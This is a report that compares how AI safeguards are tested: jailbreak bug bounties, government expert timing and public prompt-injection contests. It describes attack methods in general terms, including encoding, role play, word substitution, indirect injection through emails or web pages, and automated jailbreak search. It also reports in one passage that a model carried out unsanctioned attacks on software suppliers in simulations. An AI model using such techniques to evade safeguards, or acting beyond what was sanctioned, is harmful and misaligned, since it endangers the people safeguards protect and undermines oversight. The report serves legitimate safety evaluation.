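| System attacked | Dates | Participants | Pooled hours | Attempts | Top reward | Result |
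|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prototype classifiers | 2024, two months | 183 active | 4,720 (3,242 to 7,417) | – | $15,000 | No universal jailbreak |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, open demo | 3–10 February 2025 | 339 who passed a level | About 3,700 | Over 300,000 chats | $20,000 | One universal jailbreak; three others passed all levels |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, input and output classifiers | – | – | – | 695,000 | At least $25,000 | 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, four of them universal |
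| Claude Opus 4, exchange classifier | – | – | – | 226,000 | At least $25,000 | Two high-risk vulnerabilities, one of them universal |
| Claude Opus 4, two-stage classifiers | – | – | – | 569,000 | $35,000 | Five high-risk vulnerabilities, none universal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, production classifiers | – | – | 1,736 | 198,000 | $35,000 | One high-risk vulnerability, not universal |
| Claude Fable 5, cyber safeguards | Results published June 2026 | – | About 1,000 | About 100,000 | – | Two task-specific jailbreaks, none universal |
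| ChatGPT agent | From 29 July 2025 | – | – | – | $25,000 | – |
| GPT-5 | From 16 September 2025 | – | – | – | $25,000 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | April to 27 July 2026 | – | – | – | $25,000, later $50,000 | – |
| GPT-5.6 | From July 2026 | – | – | – | $50,000 | – |

### The prototype bounty of 2024

Anthropic announced this bounty as a search for universal jailbreaks in high-risk domains, including cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The ten questions reported by Sharma and colleagues covered only these weapons. Anthropic chose participants for their available time, red-teaming experience and ethical judgement. They ranged from university professors and professional red-teamers to newcomers.

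The mean estimate of 4,720 hours is about 26 hours for each of the 183 active participants, with a confidence interval of 18 to 41 hours. "Thousands of hours" is therefore an average of roughly two days to a week of full-time work per person, although some people may have done far more.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic still paid out $95,000. Almost $3,000 of this went to people who answered the survey about their hours. The other $92,000 or so, about six times the top reward, went to partial successes, because payments rose with the number of questions the model answered.

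The classifiers in this test refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is far too strict for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues had given priority to robustness. The bounty is good evidence that classifiers can withstand thousands of hours of attack if the developer accepts many false alarms, but much weaker evidence about a system that customers would be willing to use.

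The high refusal rate also makes the count of active participants less reliable, because triggering the classifiers three times was part of the definition. If each ordinary query independently had a 44% chance of triggering them, someone who sent only the minimum of 15 queries, with no intention of attacking anything, would have had about a 99% chance of being counted as active. Refusals probably clustered on certain subjects, so the real chance would depend on what the person asked about. Still, three blocks were weaker evidence of an attack on this system than they would be on one that rarely refuses ordinary users.

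Sharma and colleagues also reran a sample of the bounty's prompts to estimate how much each safeguard contributed. Refusal training alone reduced the share of prompts that got half-detail answers from about 16% to 14%. Adding the input classifier, which reads the prompt, reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. Most of the measured protection therefore came from the classifiers, mainly the input classifier.

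An improved version of the classifiers let through even fewer of these prompts while refusing only about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues caution that the result may not be representative, because the participants had written the prompts to beat the prototype, not the improved version. Rerunning old attacks is a useful way to check that an update has not reopened a known gap, but an attacker facing a new system would adapt to it, so the 4,720 hours count as testing of the prototype only.

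Participants tried many known techniques, including gradual escalation over several messages, role play, encoded text and text placed in images. None of the successful reports used the well-known universal jailbreaks that work on models without classifiers even though they leave the harmful request explicit. This is some evidence that the prototype would have stopped people who only copy published methods.

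### The open demo of February 2025

Anthropic's public challenge the following February did produce a universal jailbreak. The challenge probably used some version of a less strict set of classifiers that Anthropic had developed after the prototype, since both the challenge and that set covered only chemical weapons. In a sample of ordinary conversations, those classifiers raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points.

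Anthropic reports that all four participants who passed every level did so on the sixth or seventh day. The four produced one universal jailbreak, so the demo's rate was one per roughly 3,700 pooled hours, or one per more than 10,000 counting everyone who tried it.

At least two things could explain why the successes came so late. A good attack may take several days to develop, especially when each level adds a question it has to handle. Anthropic also added cash prizes only after two days, and the money may have attracted stronger participants or persuaded people to continue. It is impossible to tell which mattered more without knowing how many hours each winner spent.

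The eighth and final question was not much harder than the earlier ones for those who reached it. Six participants passed the seventh question and four of them passed the eighth, compared with 339 who passed the first.

Anthropic had promised $30,000 in prizes but paid $55,000, because it also rewarded the two participants who had passed every level without winning either prize. Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova found the universal jailbreak as a team, so an estimate of the hours spent finding it would have to include the work of both.

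Anthropic considers the demo easier than a real attack for two reasons. Participants learned from the grader at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal service it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and updated the system. However, the lack of a grader would hinder an expert less than a novice, because an expert could judge many answers without one. A real attacker could also continue for longer than a week.

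The most successful participants often encoded the request or the answer, or replaced dangerous words with harmless ones. Anthropic designed its later systems partly to catch such disguises.

### Four later systems

After the demo, Anthropic invited participants to attack classifiers that it had not yet released. It offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to its post *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Cunningham and colleagues report results for a system guarding that model and three successor systems. Participants made almost 1.7 million attempts on the four systems.

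The oldest system had separate input and output classifiers, like the prototype. Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in it over 695,000 attempts. Four of these were universal jailbreaks, and their finders reported spending an average of 27 hours on each.

The same general design had survived the entire 2024 bounty, but the later version refused only 0.073% of production traffic, about one six-hundredth of the prototype's rate. The top reward was also higher, and attackers could learn from the methods that had worked in the demo. Without a test of both versions under the same rules, we cannot tell how much each difference mattered. Still, a claim that a system withstood thousands of hours of attacks is hard to interpret without knowing how many harmless requests it refused during the test.

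Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks each answer together with the question. Participants found two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, one of which was a universal jailbreak that took 100 hours to find. The earlier average was 27 hours, which suggests a large improvement, but the 100-hour figure comes from a single finder. The other vulnerability must have taken less than 30 hours, because Cunningham and colleagues state that the fastest discovery on the production system took 30 hours and was slower than the fastest on any of the other three systems.

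The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the pair it replaced. To reduce this, Anthropic built a two-stage system in which a small classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one. Bounty participants found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, after an average of 33 hours. None of the five got the model to answer all eight questions, though experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks.

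The production system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses even less compute. Its first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity, and it sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. In 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, participants found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

These results correspond to about 53,000 attempts per high-risk vulnerability on the oldest system, 113,000 on the exchange classifier, 114,000 on the two-stage system and 198,000 on the production system. The difference between the oldest system and the next two is fairly large, but the production system's further improvement depends on a single discovery. A system as strong as the exchange classifier would have yielded one or two vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. If participants had found one more in the production system, its figure would have dropped to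 about 99,000, worse than the exchange classifier and the two-stage system.

The fastest discovery time is also an unreliable measure because it depends on how many vulnerabilities people find. The quickest of 13 discoveries is likely to be fast, whereas a single discovery sets the minimum however long it took. The production system could therefore have the longest minimum discovery time even if a typical vulnerability took no longer to find than before.

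The earlier results also make the lack of a universal jailbreak in the production system less impressive. Participants found one for every 174,000 attempts on the oldest system and one in 226,000 on the exchange classifier. At those rates, the 198,000 attempts on the production system would have produced about one, so finding none is not surprising. The two-stage system has a stronger record, with none in 569,000 attempts, but outside experts still broke it, which shows that hundreds of thousands of bounty attempts can miss a universal jailbreak that exists.

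Before testing the two-stage and production systems, Anthropic replaced some of the questions, supplied the old ones for practice, and changed the terms of the bounty. It raised the top reward to $35,000, paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions, and let participants query the model without using up credits. The higher top reward and the practice questions should have helped attackers succeed. But lower pay for partial attacks may have discouraged people from developing or reporting them, and free queries may have led people to send more, which would lower the discovery rate per attempt.

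The fairest comparisons are therefore probably between the two systems tested before these changes and between the two tested after them. In the earlier pair, the exchange classifier had about half the discovery rate of the older design. In the later pair, the production system had a lower rate than the two-stage system, but there were only six discoveries across the two, so the evidence for a real difference is weak.

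Cunningham and colleagues give pooled hours only for the production system. If participants had sent queries to the oldest system at the same pace, they would have spent about 6,100 hours on it, more than three times as long as on the production system. This estimate is very rough, since free queries may have changed the pace, but it suggests that the system with the best result may have received much less human testing than the one with the worst.

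### The standing bounty and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic now runs a year-round bounty on deployed systems with its ASL-3 protections. ASL-3 is a level in the company's safety policy that requires Anthropic to make its models "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" their knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's report on these safeguards includes bounty results, automated tests and an assessment of how well the company responds to new jailbreaks.

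A permanent bounty suits a developer that often updates its safeguards, but the hours spent on it are harder to interpret than those spent on a programme with fixed dates. If Anthropic replaces a classifier in June, the hours people spent before then are evidence about a system no longer in use. Readers could learn little about the current product from a total for the year unless Anthropic also reported the hours spent since the last major change.

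Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with additional safeguards against cyberattacks. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports that participants in a public bounty made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak but did find two task-specific ones, which Anthropic described as affecting "simpler, more dual-use tasks". None of the 2,000 submissions to a private bounty contained a jailbreak. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model concludes that breaking the cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

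These hours cannot be compared directly with those for chemical or biological weapons. An attacker who asks about a weapon wants information, but one who misuses Fable for hacking may want it to carry out a long series of actions. Many of these actions, such as looking for a flaw in a program, are also routine work for people who defend computer systems. It is therefore harder to list the questions that the model must never answer and to define a universal jailbreak as one that gets the model to answer them all.

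The public bounty produced two narrow jailbreaks, but Anthropic's own automated tests were less reassuring about simple tasks. According to SC Media, an automated attacker that could continue for 400 turns, and go back whenever the safeguards blocked it, succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that most of the tasks were simple and unrepresentative of real attacks, and that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic ones.

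Small teams of specialists had mixed results. The security firm 10a Labs spent 20 hours trying to create ransomware with Opus 4.8 behind Fable's safeguards, and failed. Trajectory Labs spent five days repeatedly attacking the same model behind an earlier version of the safeguards, using its own software tools. It got the model to exploit a Firefox vulnerability but found no universal jailbreak. The public bounty's 1,000 hours may not have included any effort as sustained as that one.

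Outsiders continued to test the model after its release, and at least one publicly claimed a jailbreak. Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic examined the researcher's examples and rejected the claim. It found that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. The first finding is plausible, because Fable's safeguards can redirect a blocked request to the less capable Opus 4.8, and a user might mistake the reply for Fable's. The second depends on Anthropic's judgement of its own product. Bounties set the questions and pass marks before anyone attacks, which leaves less room for this kind of dispute.

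### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run its biology bounties under similar rules since 2025. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) announced the first, which covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. Applicants submitted their track record and a 150-word plan, and testing began on 29 July. OpenAI opened testing of GPT-5 on 16 September with the same rewards. Both systems were already in public use when testing began.

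For GPT-5.5, OpenAI accepted applications from 23 April to 22 June 2026. It limited the test to the model in Codex Desktop, its programming application. A prompt that worked only in ordinary ChatGPT would not have qualified, so even complete results would apply to only one of the products that offer the model. OpenAI also dropped the $10,000 prize for using several prompts, though it could still make smaller awards for partial success.

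OpenAI made the programme permanent in July 2026 and doubled the reward to $50,000. The new reward applied to both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 until testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July, and only to GPT-5.6 after that. The announcement doesn't say how many people, if any, had already won. OpenAI might have doubled the reward to attract better attackers after nobody won, or equally to find out whether its repairs worked after someone did.

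The non-disclosure agreement for the bounties on ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 covered all prompts, model outputs, findings and communications. Participants could not announce that they had found a universal jailbreak, or report how many hours they had spent without finding one. The lack of public reports of a winner is therefore not evidence that nobody has won.

OpenAI has good reason to keep working jailbreaks and dangerous answers secret, but it could publish the number of participants and the hours they spent, as Sharma and colleagues did, without helping an attacker.

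An OpenAI spokesperson told SC Media that internal and external red-teaming of GPT-5, outside the bounties, had taken about 5,000 hours. After the model's release, at least three groups of researchers claimed to have jailbroken it. Their claims don't necessarily contradict the result of any biology bounty, since a group can jailbreak a model on some other subject or with a method that works on only one request. A total for all red-teaming is poor evidence about universal biological jailbreaks unless the developer states how much of that time testers spent looking for them.

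For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks, measured in the equivalent of Nvidia's A100 chip. A thousand of these chips could do that much work in about 29 days. The figure measures computing, and nobody can convert it into the hours a human attacker would need.

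## Government experts: the hours needed to find a universal jailbreak

By December 2025, specialists at UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they had tested. Their reported times for finding one range from ten minutes to more than seven hours. In Anthropic's 2024 bounty, 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours and found none. The systems may have been different, but the two kinds of test would produce very different figures even on the same system.

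### How a timed test differs from a bounty

A bounty runs for a set period, and the organisers count the attacks they receive. In a timed test, a few experts work until they find one universal jailbreak, and the result is the time the finders took rather than the total hours worked by all participants.

It isn't always clear whether the reported hours are for one person or a team. UK AISI describes its main comparison as the time "for an expert red-teamer" to find an attack, which suggests one person. Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks at UK AISI, says in *State of Jailbreaks* that the attack "took us over seven hours", which could mean a team. If three people had worked together for that long, the total would have been more than 21 person-hours.

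Government experts may also have information that a bounty participant or a criminal does not. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), UK AISI could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, the exact wording of the policy it enforces, and the labels that the classifiers gave each message as it arrived. OpenAI calls this grey-box access. An outsider whose prompt fails sees only a refusal or a blocked answer, but a tester with this access can see which part of the system stopped the prompt and why, and change only the part of the attack that caused the problem. These testers therefore probably need fewer hours than equally skilled outsiders would.

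Experience also shortens the time. OpenAI says that the private red-teaming firms it uses for successive launches build up knowledge and techniques, so they don't start from scratch with each new model. The same must be true of UK AISI. By the time of Davies's talk, his team had spent two years attacking models from most of the leading developers, and the seven hours don't include that preparation. A newcomer would first have to acquire the same knowledge or get it from someone who had it.

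A real attacker could also lose their account before finding a jailbreak. OpenAI reviews accounts that repeatedly trigger its monitors and can restrict or ban them. Six hours of failed attempts would give the company many chances to notice an attacker, but the time needed to find a jailbreak doesn't show whether it would have noticed.

Finally, the time to the first universal jailbreak doesn't show how hard the next one would be to find. Fixing the weakness the expert found might make the system very strong if it was the only serious one, but will make little difference if there are dozens like it. Only further rounds of testing can distinguish these cases.

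### The 40-fold increase

The best-known safeguard result in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares biological misuse attacks on two leading systems, Model A and Model B, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known flaw in Model A. Breaking Model B took more than seven hours and required a new, more complex attack. UK AISI describes the increase in time as about 40-fold.

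An attack counted as a success if it made the model comply with a high proportion of harmful requests that its developer had trained it to refuse. The attack on Model A succeeded 98% of the time and the attack on Model B 89%. UK AISI treats these rates as similar, but the difference matters to someone who needs many answers. An attacker who tried ten requests once each, with the same independent chance of success each time, would get all ten answers about 82% of the time from Model A and 31% from Model B. Retrying would narrow the gap. Still, reaching 98% on Model B would have taken the expert longer, so the increase in time from Model A to Model B would have been larger.

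UK AISI cautions that compliance may not be a good guide to risk, because a compliant answer can be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. It also reports that the universal jailbreaks it found reliably extracted information almost as accurate as that from a similarly capable model without safeguards. That standard is more demanding than compliance, but it is hard to compare with Anthropic's half-detail pass mark because UK AISI gives neither the number of requests nor the score an answer needed to pass.

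The expert spent the ten minutes on Model A finding and applying a flaw that other people had already made public. If the developer had fixed it a day earlier, the expert would have needed another attack, which might have taken hours. An unrepaired public flaw is a real weakness, because criminals can use it too. But the seven hours went into inventing a new attack on a different model, so the gap between the two times doesn't show that inventing an attack became 40 times harder.

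Chance could also account for some of the difference. If an expert has the same chance of succeeding in every minute of work, two equally strong systems would produce times at least 42-fold apart, in either direction, about 5% of the time, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. However, under the same assumption, a 90% confidence interval for the true ratio would run from about 2 to 800. Real times may vary less than this if every attack has to go through several stages, or more if different experts tested the two models. UK AISI also presents the pair as an example of progress, and a pair chosen for that purpose will usually show a larger change than one picked at random.

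UK AISI doesn't say whether the same company made both models. If different companies made them, some of the increase may reflect a difference between the companies that already existed when Model A came out. But the testers had six more months of practice when they attacked Model B, and they might have taken even longer without that practice.

The two times are good evidence that at least one developer's safeguards against biological misuse had become much harder to break than those of a leading model released six months earlier. They are not enough to estimate a rate of improvement. If expert time rose 40-fold every six months, a successor to Model B would take 280 hours and the model after that 11,200. UK AISI makes no such projection, and it warns readers not to treat the report as a forecast or as a comparison of particular developers. UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier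 AI Trends Report* limits the claim of improvement to "certain models and categories of harmful requests".

For a firmer comparison, an organiser could give both models to several experts who had attacked neither, have half of them start with the older one, and publish how long each expert took on each model. Even five experts would show whether their times differed by minutes or by days.

### Differences between developers and kinds of request

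Three more comparisons by UK AISI show that expert time depends greatly on the system and the request. The table also includes the 40-fold comparison.

| What differs | Less protected | Better protected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date: Models A and B, biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours | More than 42 |
| Developer: two recent models, biological misuse | 30 minutes | About 5 hours | About 10 |
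| Kind of request: one model, other misuse and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| Access to the model: open and closed weights | 20 minutes | 5 hours | 15 |

All three additional comparisons use the five-hour figure. If that figure comes from a single well-protected model, the comparisons are less independent than they look, because an unusually slow or fast test of that model would have changed all three ratios.

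Safeguards vary so much between developers that general statements about "AI models" are misleading. UK AISI found that some recent systems were still vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak. Customers and regulators therefore can't assume that a new model has strong safeguards just because a competitor's model of the same age does.

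The difference between kinds of request on the same model is even larger. Some safeguards cover only one subject. For example, a developer may add a classifier for biological weapons and rely on refusal training alone for other harmful requests. UK AISI also notes that subjects with fewer innocent uses are easier to protect, since a strict filter blocks fewer legitimate customers. Even within one category, it found malicious requests that a model answered without any jailbreak. The time to a universal jailbreak may therefore depend on the specific requests testers include as well as the subject.

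According to Davies, this unevenness is one reason outsiders struggle to tell how secure models are. A company publishes a report in which a model looks very robust, and people soon post examples of it producing something harmful. The report and the posts can both be accurate if the report is about biological weapons and the posts are about something else.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are difficult to protect because users can remove refusal training and switch off any separate monitor with little effort. The developer also can't repair a weakness in copies that people already have. Twenty minutes of work on an open model therefore gives an attacker lasting access, whereas an attack that took five hours to develop on a closed model may stop working after the next update. One possible defence is to remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never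 learns it. UK AISI describes early evidence that this can work, but considers it unclear how effective and precisely targeted it would be in practice.

A good result on a closed model also remains useful for only a limited time. The cost of building a model with a given level of ability has historically fallen quickly, so other developers, some with weak safeguards, will eventually offer the same dangerous capability. UK AISI's argument for strong safeguards is that they give governments and companies time to prepare, sometimes called an "adaptation buffer".

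### Investment in safeguards and model capability

Davies thinks the evidence so far suggests that the gains came mainly from developers' deliberate investment in separate classifiers and in training against attacks. When he started working on jailbreaks, people thought smarter models might simply recognise what an attacker was trying to do and refuse.

Part of his evidence comes from a public competition that UK AISI ran with Gray Swan. UK AISI plotted each model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, against the average success rate of attacks from the competition. More capable models tended to be slightly harder to attack, but the R² was only 0.097, so capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in attack success.

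This result shows that capability alone does not reliably protect a model. It is weaker evidence for the role of investment, which the plot doesn't measure. The plot also uses an average attack success rate, which is a poor guide to whether a universal jailbreak exists.

The comparison between kinds of request is better evidence for Davies's view. The same model took ten minutes to jailbreak for some requests and five hours for biological ones. Its general capability was the same in both tests, so the most likely cause of the 30-fold difference is the extra safeguards that developers apply to biology. Other subjects also have more innocent uses, which probably contributed to the difference because strict safeguards there would block more harmless requests.

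Greater capability can even help an attacker. UK AISI gives the example of a model that understands a language or encoding that its weaker monitor does not. A developer who releases a more capable model but keeps last year's monitor could therefore make jailbreaking easier.

### Results for named models

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* does not name the models for which it gives jailbreak times. Davies names some of the systems his team has worked on, including OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, but he does not say which system any of his times refers to. The team found attacks on both companies' systems, reported them and helped fix them. More specific results appear in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models.

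#### GPT-5.5

OpenAI reports that UK AISI needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks, using a version OpenAI supplied before release. The jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious request in a set OpenAI provided, including in longer tasks where the model took a series of actions. Success on every request is a stricter test than a high average rate of compliance, but OpenAI doesn't say how many requests there were or how good each answer had to be.

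OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. UK AISI could not check whether the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI supplied after the updates had a configuration problem. The six-hour figure applies to the system before these updates, and there is no equivalent figure for the released system. OpenAI also states that its final configuration blocked all the verified, high-severity cyber jailbreaks from a set of external red-teaming campaigns. That statement appears under a separate heading from UK AISI's test and does not confirm that the UK AISI jailbreak stopped working.

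Biological safeguards seem to have done better on the same model. In tests that OpenAI describes separately from UK AISI's, expert red-teamers could get GPT-5.5 itself to give forbidden biological answers after sustained effort. But the classifier recognised the high-priority jailbreaks, and the final safeguards blocked all those that OpenAI had verified. OpenAI doesn't report the hours spent, so the two results don't show how much longer a biological jailbreak would have taken.

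#### GPT-5.6

UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, with the grey-box access described earlier, and found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round. OpenAI improved the safeguards in response to AISI's reports. OpenAI says the testers often developed these jailbreaks "within hours", but gives no exact times. Some of the jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. The jailbroken model also appeared to keep its full ability on public tests of offensive hacking.

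By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate each jailbreak that UK AISI reported, but UK AISI still expected more testing to uncover similar ones. Its repeated success supports that expectation, because a system with only one or two weaknesses should have become much harder to break after the first repairs. OpenAI could publish how long each round took, without revealing how the attacks worked, so that readers could see whether the repairs were at least slowing the testers down.

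The GPT-5.6 results also show how little extensive automated testing can reveal about the time a skilled person needs. OpenAI had used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks, and it tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it completed without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and 0% after OpenAI strengthened them. Human experts still found other attacks in hours. They could see the monitor's reasoning, which probably helped, so the comparison doesn't prove that people are better at searching than programs with the same information.

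OpenAI's monitor was also less complete for hacking than for biology. On challenging test sets, it caught 94.8% of high-risk biological activity but only 80.6% of the equivalent cyber activity. The sets may differ in difficulty, but the figures are consistent with UK AISI's finding that protection in other subjects lags behind biology. They are also a reason not to compare the six hours for GPT-5.5 directly with the seven for Model B. The two cyber results don't refute the idea that biological safeguards kept improving after 2025, but they show that experts can still find a universal jailbreak for a newer model from a leading developer within hours in a subject other than biology.

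#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reports that its next flagship model, Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in its own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the greater robustness to new training methods, which fits Davies's emphasis on investment. But Astra is also more capable, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training from that of capability.

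The system card also describes a test in which automated attackers adapt to the model's replies over several messages. OpenAI plots how often the model withstands every attack as the number of attacks grows, which comes closer to measuring effort than a single refusal rate does. The results can't be converted into expert hours because the attackers aren't human and the test leaves out the classifiers and other safeguards that protect the product.

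The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has also published a test of Astra. It reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The test measured what the model does without being asked, not how long an attacker would need to get past its safeguards.

#### Claude Fable 5

As of December 2025, UK AISI had broken every system it tested, but Claude Fable 5 may be an exception. Anthropic stated in June 2026 that no tester, including UK AISI, had yet found a universal jailbreak for the model. This could be important evidence of progress, depending on how long UK AISI's specialists tried, which Anthropic's combined total doesn't show. If they spent five hours, their failure would not distinguish Fable 5 from Model B, which lasted more than seven. If they spent 200, Fable 5's safeguards would be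 much stronger than any in UK AISI's 2025 report.

#### Tests by CAISI

The US government was another tester in Anthropic's total for Fable 5, again without separate hours. CAISI also tested GPT-5.5 before release, but the cyber work that OpenAI describes assessed the model's abilities. CAISI had a version close to the one OpenAI launched and another with reduced refusals, and its testers switched to the second when the first refused a request. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, because refusals don't hide its skills. But the time CAISI spent on those tests doesn't measure the strength of the safeguards, since its experts did not have to defeat them. A developer that cites government testing should say which kind it was, and give hours only for the part in which the experts were trying to break the safeguards.

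### When experts automate the search

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If government testers use tools like this, they could find a universal jailbreak quickly because their tools are better rather than because the safeguards are weaker.

Davies expects this kind of competition to continue. He says his team has responded with more sophisticated attacks each time developers have made progress. He calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones. If attackers and safeguards improve at the same pace, expert time will stay the same even though an attacker with last year's methods would now fail. To measure the two improvements separately, testers could run their old attacks on each new system and their new attacks on an old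 one. They could also record the computing used as well as the hours.

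## Open arenas and mass competitions: attempts, participants and successes

Public competitions invite hundreds or thousands of people with very different skills to attack many models, usually by making a model break one particular rule at a time. Government tests, by contrast, time a few specialists on one system. Competition organisers log attempts but rarely hours, so their results are better for estimating how often attempts succeed than how long a person needs to succeed.

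Most recent competitions target AI agents through prompt injection, giving an agent instructions that lead it to break its operator's rules. The attacker can give these instructions to the agent directly (direct injection) or hide them in something the agent will read while working for someone else, such as an email or a web page (indirect injection). The attacker usually wants the agent to take an action, such as sending money or leaking a file, and may need to succeed only once.

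### Early competitions

The worldwide prompt-hacking contest HackAPrompt and the Generative Red Team challenge at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, both took place in 2023. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) cites HackAPrompt among several studies in which skilled people outperformed automated attacks.

The DEF CON event drew roughly 2,500 people, according to Stormrae (2026), a company that was promoting a larger contest of its own. Stormrae counted 14,959 participants in that contest, who tried to persuade a single AI agent to hand over a pot of cryptocurrency. Five succeeded. But the participants sent only 64,526 prompts, or about four each, so most of them hardly tested the agent. A high participant count is weak evidence of thorough testing unless the organisers also publish the number of attempts.

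*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) reports how many attackers succeeded at all, a figure that larger contests often leave out. It describes a smaller contest held for the 2024 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), in which some teams built defences to protect a secret and others tried to extract it. The contest had 163 registered teams, 44 accepted defences and 137,063 attacking chats. Only 35 teams, or 21% of those registered, broke at least one defence. The share among teams that seriously attacked is probably higher, because some teams may have registered only to submit a defence.

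The following year's conference included a contest on indirect injection, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) describes it as a way to develop attacks against specific defences.

### The agent challenge of 2025

Gray Swan and UK AISI ran their agent challenge from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Participants attacked 22 anonymised models, which acted as agents in 44 simulated scenarios, each with its own tools, rules and forbidden outcome. In one scenario, participants had to make a medical clerk reveal another patient's records. In another, they had to make a pharmaceutical sales agent charge $350 for a vial of insulin that it could legally sell for no more than $35. An automated judge ruled on each submission, and participants could appeal to human experts from government institutes.

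*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports more than 62,000 successes from 1.8 million attempts, a success rate of about 3.4%. On average, each of the almost 2,000 participants made about 900 attempts and succeeded 31 times.

The paper's own success rate is much higher, at 12.7%, because it divides successes by user sessions instead of attempts. If both figures cover the same data, there were about 490,000 sessions, with an average of three to four attempts each. Either denominator is reasonable, but comparing the 12.7% with another contest's rate per attempt would make these agents look nearly four times as easy to attack as they were.

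The average also combines direct injections, which succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, with indirect ones, which succeeded in 27.1%. This suggests agents are more vulnerable to attacks in text they read during a task than to attacks from the user. However, the two kinds of attack often had different goals, so differences between the scenarios may explain some of the gap.

Participants repeatedly made every model break the rules in every category of behaviour that the organisers targeted. This result is more striking because they had to spread their effort thinly. There were 968 combinations of model and scenario, so if every model appeared in every scenario, each combination received about 1,860 attempts on average. By comparison, all 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's production classifiers went to one system and one set of eight questions.

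The attack success rate against a model also depends on when it was added to the contest. The organisers added OpenAI's o3 late and warn that this may have inflated its rate. Participants had already spent weeks developing attacks on other models, and could try the best of these attacks on o3 straight away.

### How success grows with the number of attempts

The organisers of the agent challenge also published a plot of attack success rate against the number of queries. They selected 4,700 successful attacks, up to five for each combination of model and scenario, and replayed them on 19 models. With one query per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten queries, the figure approached 100% for most models. Some of these models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, had not been in the contest.

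The curve shows how quickly someone with a collection of proven attacks can find one that works on a particular model. Every attack in the collection had already worked on at least one model, and there were about 107 for each scenario, so 100 queries would use up nearly all of them. The threat is realistic because criminals can copy or buy attacks. But the curve leaves out all the failed attempts that went into building the collection, so it doesn't show that a person needs only ten attempts to break an agent.

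*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest on the same website and provides a curve from live attacks. Over three weeks, 464 people attacked 13 models for $40,000 in prizes. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply to the user. Participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. They saw the agent's response before choosing whether to submit an attempt for judging, and 12.8% of submissions passed.

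For each model, the number of successes rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts. There is no sign that participants were running out of successful attacks, even on the strongest models. They were not necessarily finding new ideas, since someone with one good attack can adapt it to many scenarios. For some models, the success rate increased when participants discovered a template that worked widely.

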